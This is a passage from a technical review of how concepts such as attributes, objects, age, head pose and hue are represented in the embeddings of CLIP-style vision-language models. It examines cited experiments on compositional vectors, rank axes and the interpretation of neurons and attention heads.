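With CLIP on UT-Zappos, GDE vectors from photographs scored three times as high as whole captions. GDE had the advantage of about 23,000 labelled training photographs, which the caption method did not use. The weights in step 3 also depend on captions, but equal weights gave almost the same results (13.6% on UT-Zappos and 8.2% on MIT-States), so the vectors depend little on the text encoder.

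### Curvature or length

*Not Only Text* concludes from the poor results of flat averages that linear structure is insufficient for images and that methods must respect the curvature of the sphere. This is doubtful because the embeddings' spread is small. A typical UT-Zappos photograph is 0.49 radians from the centre, and at that distance flattening makes its vector only 4% longer than a straight projection onto the tangent plane would. Such a small correction can hardly account for the rise in score from 0.9% to 13.9%.

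Vector length is a more likely cause. The flat version doesn't normalise its sums, so a combination whose sum is unusually long, or points more towards the overall mean, can score high with every photograph. GDE's last step scales every combination to length one. Normalising the flat sums before scoring would show how much of the improvement comes from curvature.

A later experiment also suggests that vector length matters. In *Compositionality with Primitives*, Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) skipped the recombination step. They computed a photograph's cosine with each attribute vector and each object vector in the tangent plane and added the two. Without the cosine's scaling by length, this total would equal the photograph's dot product with the sum of the two vectors. Using separate cosines prevents a long object vector from outweighing a short attribute vector. On Clothing16K, a collection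 of clothing photographs, the change raised the harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy from 58.8% to 92.2% for CLIP ViT-L/14. Flat factor vectors had also worked well for several concepts in the 2025 experiments on rendered images, so flat arithmetic doesn't always fail on image embeddings.

UT-Zappos was an exception, with separate cosines lowering CLIP's harmonic mean from 16.4% to 8.0% when added. Vaish and colleagues attribute the drop to the low variance of the shoe embeddings, because whitening them raised the variance and brought the score up to 13.8%. But a cosine in the tangent plane doesn't change when all vectors grow by the same factor, so low overall variance can't be the direct cause. Whitening also strengthens weak directions relative to strong ones, which would explain the improvement if material varies along weak directions.

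### Hyperbolic models

Some image-text models place their embeddings in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin. This suits hierarchies, because general concepts can sit near the centre and specific ones further out. *Not Only Text* tests one such model, MERU. On UT-Zappos, its score rose from 1.4% with captions to 4.7% with GDE vectors from photographs. On MIT-States, it rose from 3.1% to 3.3%.

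In a more controlled comparison, Vaish and colleagues tested MERU and another hyperbolic model, HyCoCLIP, against a CLIP model with the same architecture and training data. When every combination in MIT-States was a candidate, the harmonic means from separate cosines were 6.6% for CLIP and MERU and 7.9% for HyCoCLIP. Additive structure therefore doesn't depend on a spherical space, and hyperbolic space gives at most a modest advantage. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, reached 8.2%, but it is a larger model.

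They also tried a second kind of concept vector, the point on the curved surface closest on average to all images with a given label, instead of an average in the tangent plane. On MIT-States the two kinds performed about equally well, but on images with spurious attributes the second worked much better for the hyperbolic models. MERU's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 32% with captions, 39% with tangent-plane vectors and 63% with points on the surface. The matching CLIP model reached 64% with either kind of vector, so the choice of average matters more in hyperbolic space, but using hyperbolic space did not raise accuracy above CLIP's.

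### Removing backgrounds with photographs

*Not Only Text* repeats the tests on spurious attributes with vectors from photographs. Step 4 gives each group equal weight, so a rare group, such as water birds on land, counts as much as a common one. The classifier then uses only the object vectors.

| Method, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: gap | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: gap |
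|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot captions | 44.4% | 40.0 | 74.4% | 12.4 |
| Factor vectors from captions | 64.6% | 23.3 | 83.9% | 1.6 |
| Linear probe | 65.4% | 32.3 | 30.4% | 64.2 |
| FairerCLIP, a debiasing method | 86.0% | 6.1 | 85.2% | 2.5 |
| GDE vectors from photographs | 86.4% | 5.0 | 87.5% | 0.4 |

Of the five methods in the table, the linear probe had the highest average accuracy on both datasets, at 97.7% and 94.6%, but its worst-group accuracy was low because it was trained on unbalanced data. GDE removed most of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy using only averages. With a quarter of the training photographs, worst-group accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the result with the full training set.

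Equal weighting requires a background label for every training image. Vaish and colleagues report almost the same worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 85.7%, from plain averages over all images of each type of bird, which need no group labels. This is surprising because, in an unbalanced set, such an average should carry some of the usual background into the bird vector, just as a missing blue circle shifts the "red" vector towards circles. The worst-group accuracy with DINOv2, 49%, is closer to what one would expect.

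### When captions and photographs disagree

Concept vectors made from captions often perform about as well as those made from photographs. In tests by Vaish and colleagues on MIT-States, CLIP ViT-L/14 reached a harmonic mean of 10.6% with vectors from captions naming one concept and 10.9% with vectors from photographs. The differences are larger in three situations.

Captions give worse vectors when the text encoder handles the words poorly. The labels in UT-Zappos, a dataset of shoes, include materials such as "nubuck" and "hair calf", which few people mention in captions. Photographs gave much better vectors than captions for CLIP, but the two did equally well for SigLIP, whose caption vectors were already far more accurate than CLIP's.

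Photographs give worse concept vectors when the concept usually appears alongside the same things. In *Not Only Text*, Stable Diffusion generated pictures from the composed vectors. The "inflated" vector produced round objects, and the "boat" vector added water, even in a desert. Adding "tiger" to "horse" produced something close to a zebra. A "boat" vector made from captions can avoid the water if the researcher writes captions that place boats in many settings.

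The class name "waterbird" also implies water, so on Waterbirds, photographs of both kinds of bird on both backgrounds can separate the bird from the water more completely than captions containing that word. On CelebA, where the captions for hair colour don't mention gender, vectors from captions came within four points of those from photographs on the worst group.

The modality gap also means that a vector from captions needs some adjustment before researchers can apply it to images. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) average the embeddings of several captions per concept and subtract the mean of each modality. *CLAY* (2026) describes a method that rotates image embeddings towards the mean caption, flattens the sphere around that point and keeps only the directions that a set of captions spans.

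Canizales and colleagues use caption vectors to find out which concepts a classifier depends on. They erase concepts from an image's embedding and check whether the predicted class changes. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, the prediction stayed the same when they erased every concept in their vocabulary except "harbour". This suggests that the classifier relies on the background, but the caption vector for "harbour" may also point partly towards ships. Vectors from photographs of harbours with and without ships would help distinguish these explanations.

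### Reading the low accuracies

Accuracy on MIT-States was only 11.5%, but this can still support a claim about structure, because guessing among 28,175 pairs would be right about 0.004% of the time. The whole captions, which don't have to be additive, reached only 7.7%, so weak additivity can't be the main reason for the low score.

Most of the errors come from the adjectives. Factor vectors identified 21.4% of adjectives and 50.8% of objects. If the two kinds of error were independent, 10.9% of pairs would be right, close to the actual 11.5%. For whole captions, the same calculation gives 7.7%, which matches the measured figure. Combining the attribute with the object therefore adds little difficulty for CLIP beyond recognising each one. Vaish and colleagues also found that the vectors for whole MIT-States pairs correlated more strongly with the object vectors (0.83 to 0.90) than with the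 attribute vectors (0.51 to 0.53), which suggests that attributes move the embedding less than objects do.

Ambiguous labels must account for some of these errors. A bucket can be both old and rusty, but the test accepts only one adjective for each photograph. *Not Only Text* also attributes the weaker results on MIT-States to noisy annotations. Asking people to mark every adjective that fits each test photograph would show how many of the answers scored as wrong are acceptable.

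The list of candidates also has a large effect on accuracy. When *Not Only Text* restricted the candidates to pairs that occur in MIT-States, the best accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 8.3% to 45.3% for whole captions and from 8.5% to 36.1% for GDE vectors from photographs. The embeddings were the same in both cases, so accuracy on this dataset means little without the number of candidates.

Missing combinations matter mainly for vectors from photographs. Fewer than 5% of the possible MIT-States pairs appear in the training set, so an attribute's average covers only the few objects that occur with it. The number of photographs is less likely to be the problem, since MIT-States has about 260 per attribute and 120 per object, and Bensaid and colleagues estimated that a class name is only as useful as four to eight labelled images. By that estimate the photographs should have scored well above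 the captions, but they scored 8.6% against 11.1% for whole captions. Noisy labels and unbalanced averages could each explain the shortfall. Fitting all the factor vectors at once by least squares would correct for the imbalance among the pairs that do occur, and any remaining shortfall would be easier to attribute to the labels.

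## Attributes that vary continuously, such as age, head pose and hue

MIT-States labels a bucket either "old" or not, although age is a matter of degree. For a continuous attribute, the natural linear claim is that some direction in the embedding space orders images by that attribute. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, call such a direction a rank axis and look for rank axes in seven encoders.

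### Order along a direction

A vector v of length one is a rank axis for age if an older face never has a smaller dot product with v than a younger face does. Real encoders don't achieve this for every pair of faces, so Sonthalia and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation to measure how nearly it holds. The calculation replaces the ages and the dot products with their ranks. If there are no ties, the correlation is

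ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of images and d is the difference between an image's two ranks. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives −1 and an unrelated order gives about 0. Suppose that people aged 5, 20, 35, 50 and 80 have dot products of 0.10, 0.30, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.90. Only the 20-year-old and the 35-year-old are in the wrong order, so Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

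A rank axis is a form of linear readout, and it requires less than a constant shift does. Ten years of ageing may move the embedding a long way in childhood and hardly at all in middle age, and the path may bend, as long as the embedding's dot product with the axis keeps rising. But the order must also hold across different people, lighting and backgrounds.

### Age, crowds and photographic quality

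Three of the seven encoders are contrastive image-text models: CLIP's ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, and an OpenCLIP model built on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Three are image-only encoders with the same kinds of architecture, and the seventh is DINOv2. Sonthalia and colleagues fit each axis by linear regression on labelled images and measure ρ on test images.

They compare the result with the untrained baseline, a small nonlinear network trained on the frozen embeddings, and the whole encoder fine-tuned on the attribute. The nonlinear network estimates how much ordering information the embeddings contain in any form. The table gives averages over the seven encoders.

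| Attribute and dataset | Untrained encoder | Rank axis | Nonlinear regressor | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, Adience | 0.266 | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.910 |
| Age, UTKFace | 0.199 | 0.766 | 0.776 | 0.799 |
| Crowd size, UCF-QNRF | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.854 | 0.886 |
| Crowd size, ShanghaiTech-A | 0.120 | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.689 |
| Aesthetic rating, AVA | 0.156 | 0.653 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| Image quality, KonIQ-10k | 0.435 | 0.761 | 0.793 | 0.901 |
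| Decade of the photograph | 0.324 | 0.680 | 0.688 | 0.722 |
| Head pitch | 0.405 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.975 |
| Head yaw | 0.078 | 0.434 | 0.597 | 0.967 |
| Head roll | 0.151 | 0.218 | 0.326 | 0.859 |

On Adience, a dataset of faces in eight age groups, a single direction closes 97% of the performance gap between the untrained encoder and the nonlinear regressor. The result for crowd size is similar. The architecture alone accounts for little of this ordering, except on KonIQ-10k, a dataset of photographs with natural distortions that people rated for quality. Blur and noise change simple pixel statistics, which an untrained network preserves.

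The last two columns are only estimates, although Sonthalia and colleagues call them upper bounds. On ShanghaiTech-A, which has 300 images for training and validation, the fine-tuned encoders do worse than the rank axis. The averages can also hide large differences for individual models. For head pitch, the linear and nonlinear averages are almost equal, but DINOv2 scores 0.716 with a rank axis and 0.986 with the nonlinear regressor. Pitch is ordered almost perfectly in DINOv2's embeddings, but along a curved path rather than a single direction.

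Embeddings can rank images well by an attribute without predicting its value accurately. On UCF-QNRF, the OpenCLIP ConvNeXt has a ρ of 0.86, but a linear regressor on its embeddings miscounts crowds by 246 people on average, compared with 80 for CLIP-EBC, a specialised counting method. Age is closer to a true linear scale. On UTKFace, a linear regressor on the same encoder's embeddings is off by 4.25 years, compared with 3.83 years for a specialised method that adds an attention network and learned captions.

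### An axis from two photographs or two captions

A user who wants to sort an album by age may have no ages to train on. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore tried taking one image from each end of the scale and using the direction between them:

v = (f(oldest) − f(youngest)) / ‖f(oldest) − f(youngest)‖.

On Adience, two images gave an average ρ of about 0.75, while regression on equally few labelled images gave a ρ close to 0. The difference between two embeddings contains the shift due to age and the shifts due to everything else that differs between the images. Choosing extreme ages maximizes the age shift without enlarging the other shifts. Averaging several images at each extreme then shrinks the other shifts, as it does for factor vectors.

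Axes from extreme images matched or beat regression on ordinary labelled images up to about 1,000 images. With about 1,000 images, regression on Adience closed 95% of the gap in performance between the untrained encoder and regression on the full training set of more than 11,000 images.

An axis learned on one dataset works less well on another. On UTKFace, the age axis learned from Adience has a ρ of 0.68, compared with 0.81 for UTKFace's own axis. On Adience, the UTKFace axis has a ρ of 0.55, compared with 0.91 for Adience's own. Sonthalia and colleagues attribute this to differences in quality between the datasets. The range of ages may also matter, because their UTKFace subset covers only ages 21 to 60, while Adience includes children.

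The two age axes transfer fairly well even though the cosine between them is only 0.36, because directions in which face embeddings hardly vary affect the angle between the axes but not how they order the faces. A transferred axis can even beat one trained on the target dataset. The crowd axis from UCF-QNRF, which has four times as many training images, scores 0.82 on ShanghaiTech-A, compared with 0.75 for ShanghaiTech-A's own axis.

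Unrelated axes provide a necessary baseline, and their scores can be well above zero. The aesthetic axis from AVA scores 0.49 on the crowd images of ShanghaiTech-B, so its score of 0.45 on KonIQ-10k is not good evidence of a shared representation of quality.

Captions can also define an axis, just as they can serve as text probes. Sonthalia and colleagues searched 500 single captions and 100 pairs describing opposite extremes, and averaged the results over the three contrastive models. On Adience, the best single caption scored 0.670 and the best pair 0.782, compared with 0.917 for regression on images. Pairs usually do better, probably because subtracting one caption from another removes whatever the two share. Crowd size is an exception, since on UCF-QNRF the best pair scored 0.315 and the best single caption 0.523, both far below the 0.867 from regression.

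### Why yaw and roll fail

Pitch is nodding, yaw is turning the head left or right, and roll is tilting it towards a shoulder. The data come from 24 videos of people sitting about a metre from a camera. Sonthalia and colleagues held out six videos for testing, so the 4,531 test frames show only a few people, and small differences between results mean little. The table compares the contrastive models with DINOv2 and an image-only ResNet-50. Every row except the one marked "nonlinear" is for a rank axis.

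| Attribute | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ConvNeXt | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | ResNet-50, image-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, Adience | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Crowd size, UCF-QNRF | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Aesthetic rating, AVA | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Pitch | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Yaw | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Yaw, nonlinear | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
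| Roll | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

The choice between a residual network, a transformer and a ConvNeXt makes little difference for age and crowd size when the models are trained with a contrastive image-text objective. It seems to matter for yaw, but the ResNet-50 and the ViT swap places in the ranking when the regressor is nonlinear. The ConvNeXt's lead can't be attributed to its architecture, because it also has more than twice as many parameters as either of the others and takes larger images (320 pixels across, compared with 224).

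All of these architectures can represent yaw. Fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B/32 raises its score from 0.36 to 0.99 with the same 224-pixel input. DINOv2's larger 518-pixel input may explain some of its advantage, but 224 pixels are evidently enough. The information must therefore be lost, or become hard to read, because of what the encoder learned.

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that an attribute's ρ depends on how much it varies in the training data. The result for yaw is hard to reconcile with this, since photographs on the web show heads turned in all directions. A likelier explanation is that captions seldom mention which way a head is turned, so the contrastive loss doesn't penalise an encoder for discarding that information.

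Mirror images may explain why embeddings preserve pitch. Reflecting a photograph reverses yaw and roll but leaves pitch unchanged, and nearly every caption fits both versions equally well. An encoder that gave the two the same embedding would lose the sign of yaw and roll but keep pitch. One test is to rank faces by how far they turn, regardless of direction; ρ should be much higher if this explanation is right.

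Captions can't fully explain low yaw scores, because the image-only ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt score only 0.31 and 0.38. The roll scores are clearer evidence against image-text training, since each of the three contrastive models scores lower than the image-only encoder of the same kind.

Some of the missing information may still be present before the encoder pools its patch vectors into one embedding. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) rotated pictures in one-degree steps and trained linear regressors to predict the angle from all the patch vectors of multimodal chatbots' visual encoders. The regressors' average error was below 3 degrees for both CLIP and SigLIP. The chatbots did far worse. LLaVA-OneVision, which uses SigLIP, answered "90 degrees" for 149 of 180 rotations of a dog photograph.

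The small error is weaker evidence for a general orientation direction than it seems. Gopinath and colleagues trained a separate regressor for each picture, and nearly every test angle was within a degree or two of a training angle. For CLIP in LLaVA-1.5, each regressor had 589,824 inputs and 288 training images. A regressor on raw pixels might also do well under these conditions, but they don't report one. When they rotated the background as well, the estimate for the object in front became almost random. The patch vectors clearly change with the angle, but the relation may differ from picture to picture.

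The choice of layer may matter as well as pooling. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) examines small generative models, which produce text instead of matching captions to images. In some, linear probes could predict the orientation of nearby objects from the middle layers of the visual encoder, but accuracy fell in the later layers.

### Why a full circle needs a plane

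The circularity of angles does not explain why yaw fails, because the videos cover only −75 to 75 degrees, and a rank axis can order angles within that range. Suppose the embedding for angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ). The second coordinate rises from −90 to 90 degrees, so it would order every head correctly. A 15-degree turn changes it by 0.26 near the front and by only 0.10 near the side, but Spearman's correlation depends only on order. Roll covers just 90 degrees, so circularity does not explain its failure either.

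Over a full turn, however, no direction v can give every angle a different dot product if the embedding changes continuously with the angle. The dot product with v then changes continuously too. It is highest at one angle and lowest at another, and it passes through every intermediate value on both arcs between them. At least two angles therefore share each intermediate value, however many dimensions the embedding has.

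Two directions are enough to represent a circular attribute. One regressor can predict cos θ and another sin θ, which together determine the angle, and Gopinath and colleagues set up their regressors this way. The two directions span a plane, which is the equivalent of a rank axis for a circular attribute. Using both also handles the wraparound from 360 to 0 degrees correctly. The ordinary average of 359 and 1 degrees is 180, but the average of the two points on the circle lies in the direction of 0.

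### Why shape and orientation can't simply add

Even a plane for orientation can't be shared by all shapes. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so the encoder receives the same image and must output the same embedding. In an additive decomposition,

mean + u(square) + u(0°) = mean + u(square) + u(90°),

and therefore u(0°) = u(90°). But the same two vectors apply to hearts, so the decomposition also gives an upright heart and a heart on its side the same embedding. An encoder that can tell the two hearts apart can't be exactly additive in shape and orientation.

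The size of the error depends on how the embeddings move. During a full turn, a heart returns to its starting image once, an ellipse twice and a square four times. Suppose each shape's embedding follows a circle of the same size, completing one lap each time the image repeats. The best shared vector for each orientation is then the average of the three paths at that orientation, and these vectors explain only a third of the variance that rotation causes.

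Uselis and colleagues restricted the angles in dSprites to less than 90 degrees, but this doesn't remove the problem. A square turned by 80 degrees looks like one turned by 10 degrees the other way, so its embedding is almost back to that of the unrotated square, while the heart's embedding at 80 degrees is not close to that of the unrotated heart. Some of the variance that additive decompositions leave unexplained on dSprites must therefore come from the geometry of the shapes, and it would remain in any continuous encoder that represents the heart's orientation.

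Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*. If the transformations form a finite group, such as rotations in equal steps, no continuous encoder can represent only the transformation in one subspace and everything else in another for all images. Their example is an equilateral triangle with a tiny mark on one corner. Rotating it by 120 degrees gives almost the same image, but the two images would have to be far apart in the orientation subspace, so the encoder could not be continuous.

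They also found the problem in practice. Autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) mostly captured rotation in a single coordinate when all the images showed the digit 4. When the images showed all ten digits, the autoencoders failed to do this, and the variance due to rotation did not fit into any low-dimensional subspace.

Bouchacourt and colleagues propose representing a rotation by a linear map, a matrix that multiplies the whole vector, instead of by a vector to be added. For the three shapes above, whose paths would lie in separate planes, the matrix could turn the heart's plane by θ, the ellipse's by 2θ and the square's by 4θ. The same matrix would then rotate all three shapes. Fitting such a matrix to CLIP's embeddings of rotated shapes would show how much of the unexplained variance follows this pattern.

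### The geometry of hue

Hue is also circular, running from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. It has a degenerate case like the square's, because changing the hue of a grey object has no effect. The circle of hues must therefore shrink to a point as colours fade to grey, so an embedding can't represent colour exactly as the sum of a hue vector and a saturation vector.

The most detailed picture of the circle comes from generative models. For each of 100 equally spaced hues, *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) averaged the vectors that the visual encoders of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3 pass to their language models. After subtracting the overall mean, it found that the hues formed a closed but uneven loop, with the greens close together. The pattern was nearly the same in all three models,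 with correlations of at least 0.93 between their tables of hue similarities.

The loop doesn't lie flat in a plane. On a flat circle, the cosine between two hues falls steadily until they are opposite each other. Savietto and colleagues found that it fell for about the first 90 degrees, reached a minimum and then rose again in places. A loop in four dimensions can behave this way. If it goes round once in one plane and twice in another, with equal radii, the cosine between hues Δ degrees apart is

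½ cos Δ + ½ cos 2Δ,

which falls to −0.56 at about 104 degrees and climbs back to 0 at 180. A plane is therefore the minimum for hue, and these models use more.

Savietto and colleagues attribute the crowding of greens to the influence of colour words. But they spaced the hues equally on the HSV wheel, which rearranges red, green and blue values, and equal steps on it don't look equal to people. Many neighbouring greens on the wheel look alike, so the crowding may partly reflect human-like perception or the choice of wheel. Repeating the measurement with perceptually equal steps would separate these possibilities. Distances between hues in the embeddings are better than distances on the wheel at predicting how confidently the models match colours (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66).

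For contrastive encoders, the evidence on hue consists mostly of distances between colours, which don't show whether hue has its own plane. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) rendered 330 standard colours as shaded spheres and compared the distances between their embeddings with distances derived from a survey in which 2,496 people sorted colours into overlapping categories. The rank correlation was 0.44 to 0.56 for five CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP models, and 0.67 for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. In the contrastive models, agreement with the survey was high at the input and declined through the layers. As with yaw, training on captions seems to preserve less of the visual detail that captions omit.

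The contrastive models keep the colour of the main object. On photographs, Igali and Shamoi's linear probes predicted its colour 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than the background's, while probes on masked autoencoders showed almost no difference. This may be because captions are more likely to mention a red car than the grey wall behind it.

Hue can also account for little of the embedding when other attributes vary. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) tested models on 360 photographs of rocks. They arranged the rocks in eight dimensions according to each model's similarities, then rotated and stretched this arrangement to match dimensions rated by people. For a large contrastive CLIP encoder, the correlation with human ratings was 0.86 for lightness but only 0.09 for the red-green dimension. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B,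 a generative model that rated the rocks in pairs, the correlations were 0.92 for lightness and 0.75 for red-green.

CLIP may still have a red-green direction despite the low figure, because reducing a large embedding to eight dimensions discards anything that contributes little to the distances. When Sanders and colleagues used ten dimensions instead of eight for the generative model GPT-4o, its red-green correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.80. They don't report the same test for CLIP, and a linear probe on the full embedding would be more direct. The generative models' results may also reflect knowledge learned from text. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) reports that GPT-4's colour similarities match those of people with typical colour vision.

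CLIP's text probes handle grey, black and white poorly. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) used a CLIP model with a ResNet-type encoder to compare images of single shapes on plain backgrounds with captions naming eleven colours. When the shape was black, white or grey and the background was coloured, the caption "The color of the object is" followed by the background's colour scored highest 99.8% of the time. When the shape and background had different hues, the caption naming the shape's colour scored highest in 83% of cases. If grey lies near the centre of the loop of hues, any coloured region would raise the score of the caption naming its hue, while a grey region would do little to raise the score of the "grey" caption.

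## Neurons and attention heads that carry concepts in residual networks and vision transformers

An encoder computes the embedding last, so any direction for "red" or "square" in it must come from earlier parts of the network. Researchers have looked for these parts among neurons and attention heads. A neuron in a residual network is one channel of a layer and has one activation value for each region of the image. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer, each with its own weights.

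### A neuron as a direction

The activations of a layer's neurons form a vector x. The activation of one neuron is the dot product of x with a vector that has a 1 in that neuron's place and 0 everywhere else. A concept that a single neuron carries therefore has a direction, which is a coordinate axis. A concept can also be represented linearly by a direction that combines many neurons, but examining neurons one at a time would not reveal that direction.

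The contrastive loss does not encourage concepts to align with the coordinates of the final embedding, but the ReLU operation inside a residual network does encourage them to align with individual neurons. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, replacing negative activations with zero, so rotating the activations beforehand would change the result.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues examined the final convolutional layer of four CLIP models, mainly the ResNet-50x4. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man and spiders, drawings of Spider-Man, and an image of the word "spider". They call such neurons multimodal and compare them with a neuron that neuroscientists reported in 2005, which responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of the actress Halle Berry. A person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older network trained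 without captions, responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

To identify a neuron, they adjusted an artificial image step by step until it activated the neuron strongly, collected the real images that activated the neuron most, and tested the neuron on images of English words. Of 50 neurons sampled from the layer, they judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 6% uninterpretable, and 18% polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. Neurons also seemed to them easier to interpret than random directions, but they did not count how many random directions were interpretable.

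The most strongly activating images show only one end of a neuron's activation range. Goh and colleagues hand-labelled about 650 images from the whole range of a Donald Trump neuron. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, while photographs of associates such as Mike Pence gave weaker activations. A larger activation does not always mean more of the same thing, since another neuron responds most strongly to African flags and country names, but its medium activations come mostly from pictures of people of African descent.

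Many concepts have no dedicated neuron. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, reports that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the city corresponded to a direction or a more complex shape in activation space. CLIP also represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons.

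Such combinations can be small. A linear probe using only three neurons per class on average put the right ImageNet class among its top five answers 56.4% of the time. Goh and colleagues also found combinations for emotion words, such as "success" plus "grumpy" for "jealous". To check these, they raised the activation of each combination's top neuron on a blank image and confirmed that the emotion word's score rose. They had first removed some neurons from the combinations by hand, so the examples look tidier than the raw results.

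### The embedding as a sum of contributions

A vision transformer is easier to take apart because each layer adds its output to a running total. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use this to write the embedding as a sum. A layer consists of an attention block and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The final projection is linear, so it can be applied to each block's output before adding. The output of an attention block is itself a sum over heads and image patches. Patch i, through head h in layer l, contributes

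c(i, l, h) = P · a(i, l, h) · W(l, h) · z(i, l),

where z is the patch's vector when it enters the layer, W is the head's fixed matrix, a is the attention weight and P is the final projection. A normalisation step before the projection also rescales the total by an amount that depends on the image. Gandelsman and colleagues record this amount for each image and include it in P.

Each contribution is a vector in the space that images and captions share. Its dot product with a caption embedding is the amount it adds to that caption's score before the image embedding is scaled to length one.

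To find out which contributions matter, they used mean-ablation, which replaces a contribution with its average over many images. They tested three OpenCLIP models on ImageNet. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs reduced ViT-L/14's accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing those of every attention block except the last four also had little effect. The earlier layers are still necessary, because they produce the vectors that the late heads combine.

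### Naming a head with captions

The last four layers of ViT-L/14 have 64 heads. Gandelsman and colleagues describe each head with an algorithm called TextSpan, which picks captions from a pool of 3,498 sentences. It works as follows:

1. Collect the head's contributions for many images, and project the caption embeddings onto the space that these contributions span.
2. Compute the dot product of every caption with every contribution.
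3. Select the caption whose dot products vary most from image to image.
4. Remove the component along that caption from all the contributions and all the other captions.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are enough captions.

The fourth step prevents the algorithm from choosing near-synonyms. Suppose a head's contributions for four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the captions are "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.8, 0.6) and "large" at (0, 1). The variances of their dot products are 9, 6.12 and 1, so the algorithm picks "red". Removing the first coordinate leaves "crimson" with a variance of 0.36 and "large" with 1, so the algorithm picks "large" next.

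For some heads, the top captions share a theme:

| Head in ViT-L/14 | Label | Some of the top captions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | shapes | a semicircular arch; an isosceles triangle; an oval |
| Layer 22, head 11 | colours | a charcoal gray color; sepia-toned photograph; image with a red color |
| Layer 23, head 10 | counting | image with six subjects; image with four people; the number fifteen |
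| Layer 22, head 8 | letters | a photo with the letter V; a photo with the letter F |

No single head covers all colours. The top captions for head 0 in layer 21 mostly mention greys and sepia, while those for head 9 in layer 21 and head 10 in layer 22 mostly mention hues such as orange and pink. A factor vector for "red" could therefore be the sum of contributions from several heads. Other heads have no evident theme. For example, the top captions for head 3 in layer 21 include a timekeeping mechanism, Canadian lakes and Andorra.

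Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto 60 captions, mean-ablated everything else, and got an accuracy of 72.77%. They conclude that a 60-dimensional space can approximate each head's 768-dimensional output. Most of this reduction comes from the architecture. ViT-L/14 divides a vector of 1,024 numbers among 16 heads, so each head computes 64 numbers, and its output can vary in only about 64 dimensions whatever the network has learned. Sixty well-chosen directions would recover most of that space even if they had no meaning.

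The captions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every size from 10 to 60, which is better evidence for them. But the pool of captions partly depended on the results. After seeing the first patterns, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more captions of the same kinds, such as colours and letters, which made these themes easier to find.

### Testing the labels

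Researchers can test a head's label by removing the head. Gandelsman and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, where the background is the spurious attribute. They read the captions for every head, marked the heads whose captions described places, and mean-ablated them. For comparison, they removed ten random heads and kept the best result from five attempts. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

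| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Place heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The place heads clearly matter more than random ones. But for ViT-L/14, removing random heads produced as much as 10 of the 25 points gained, so the labels can't account for the whole gain.

Grouping the contributions by patch also shows where in the image a caption's score comes from. Gandelsman and colleagues added up each patch's contributions, took the dot product with the caption for the image's class, and marked the patches above a threshold as the object. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, this labeled 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best of six earlier methods. The mean overlap with the true regions (intersection divided by union) was 54.5%, compared with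 47.5%. The image's score along the class direction therefore comes mainly from the patches that show the object.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) criticises the head labels because a person must interpret each head's captions, which are too generic for a particular task. On the Waterbirds dataset, it also found components that encode the association between bird and background, rather than the background alone. A head with captions about lakes could encode either one. Removing a head that encodes only the background also destroys information that another task may need.

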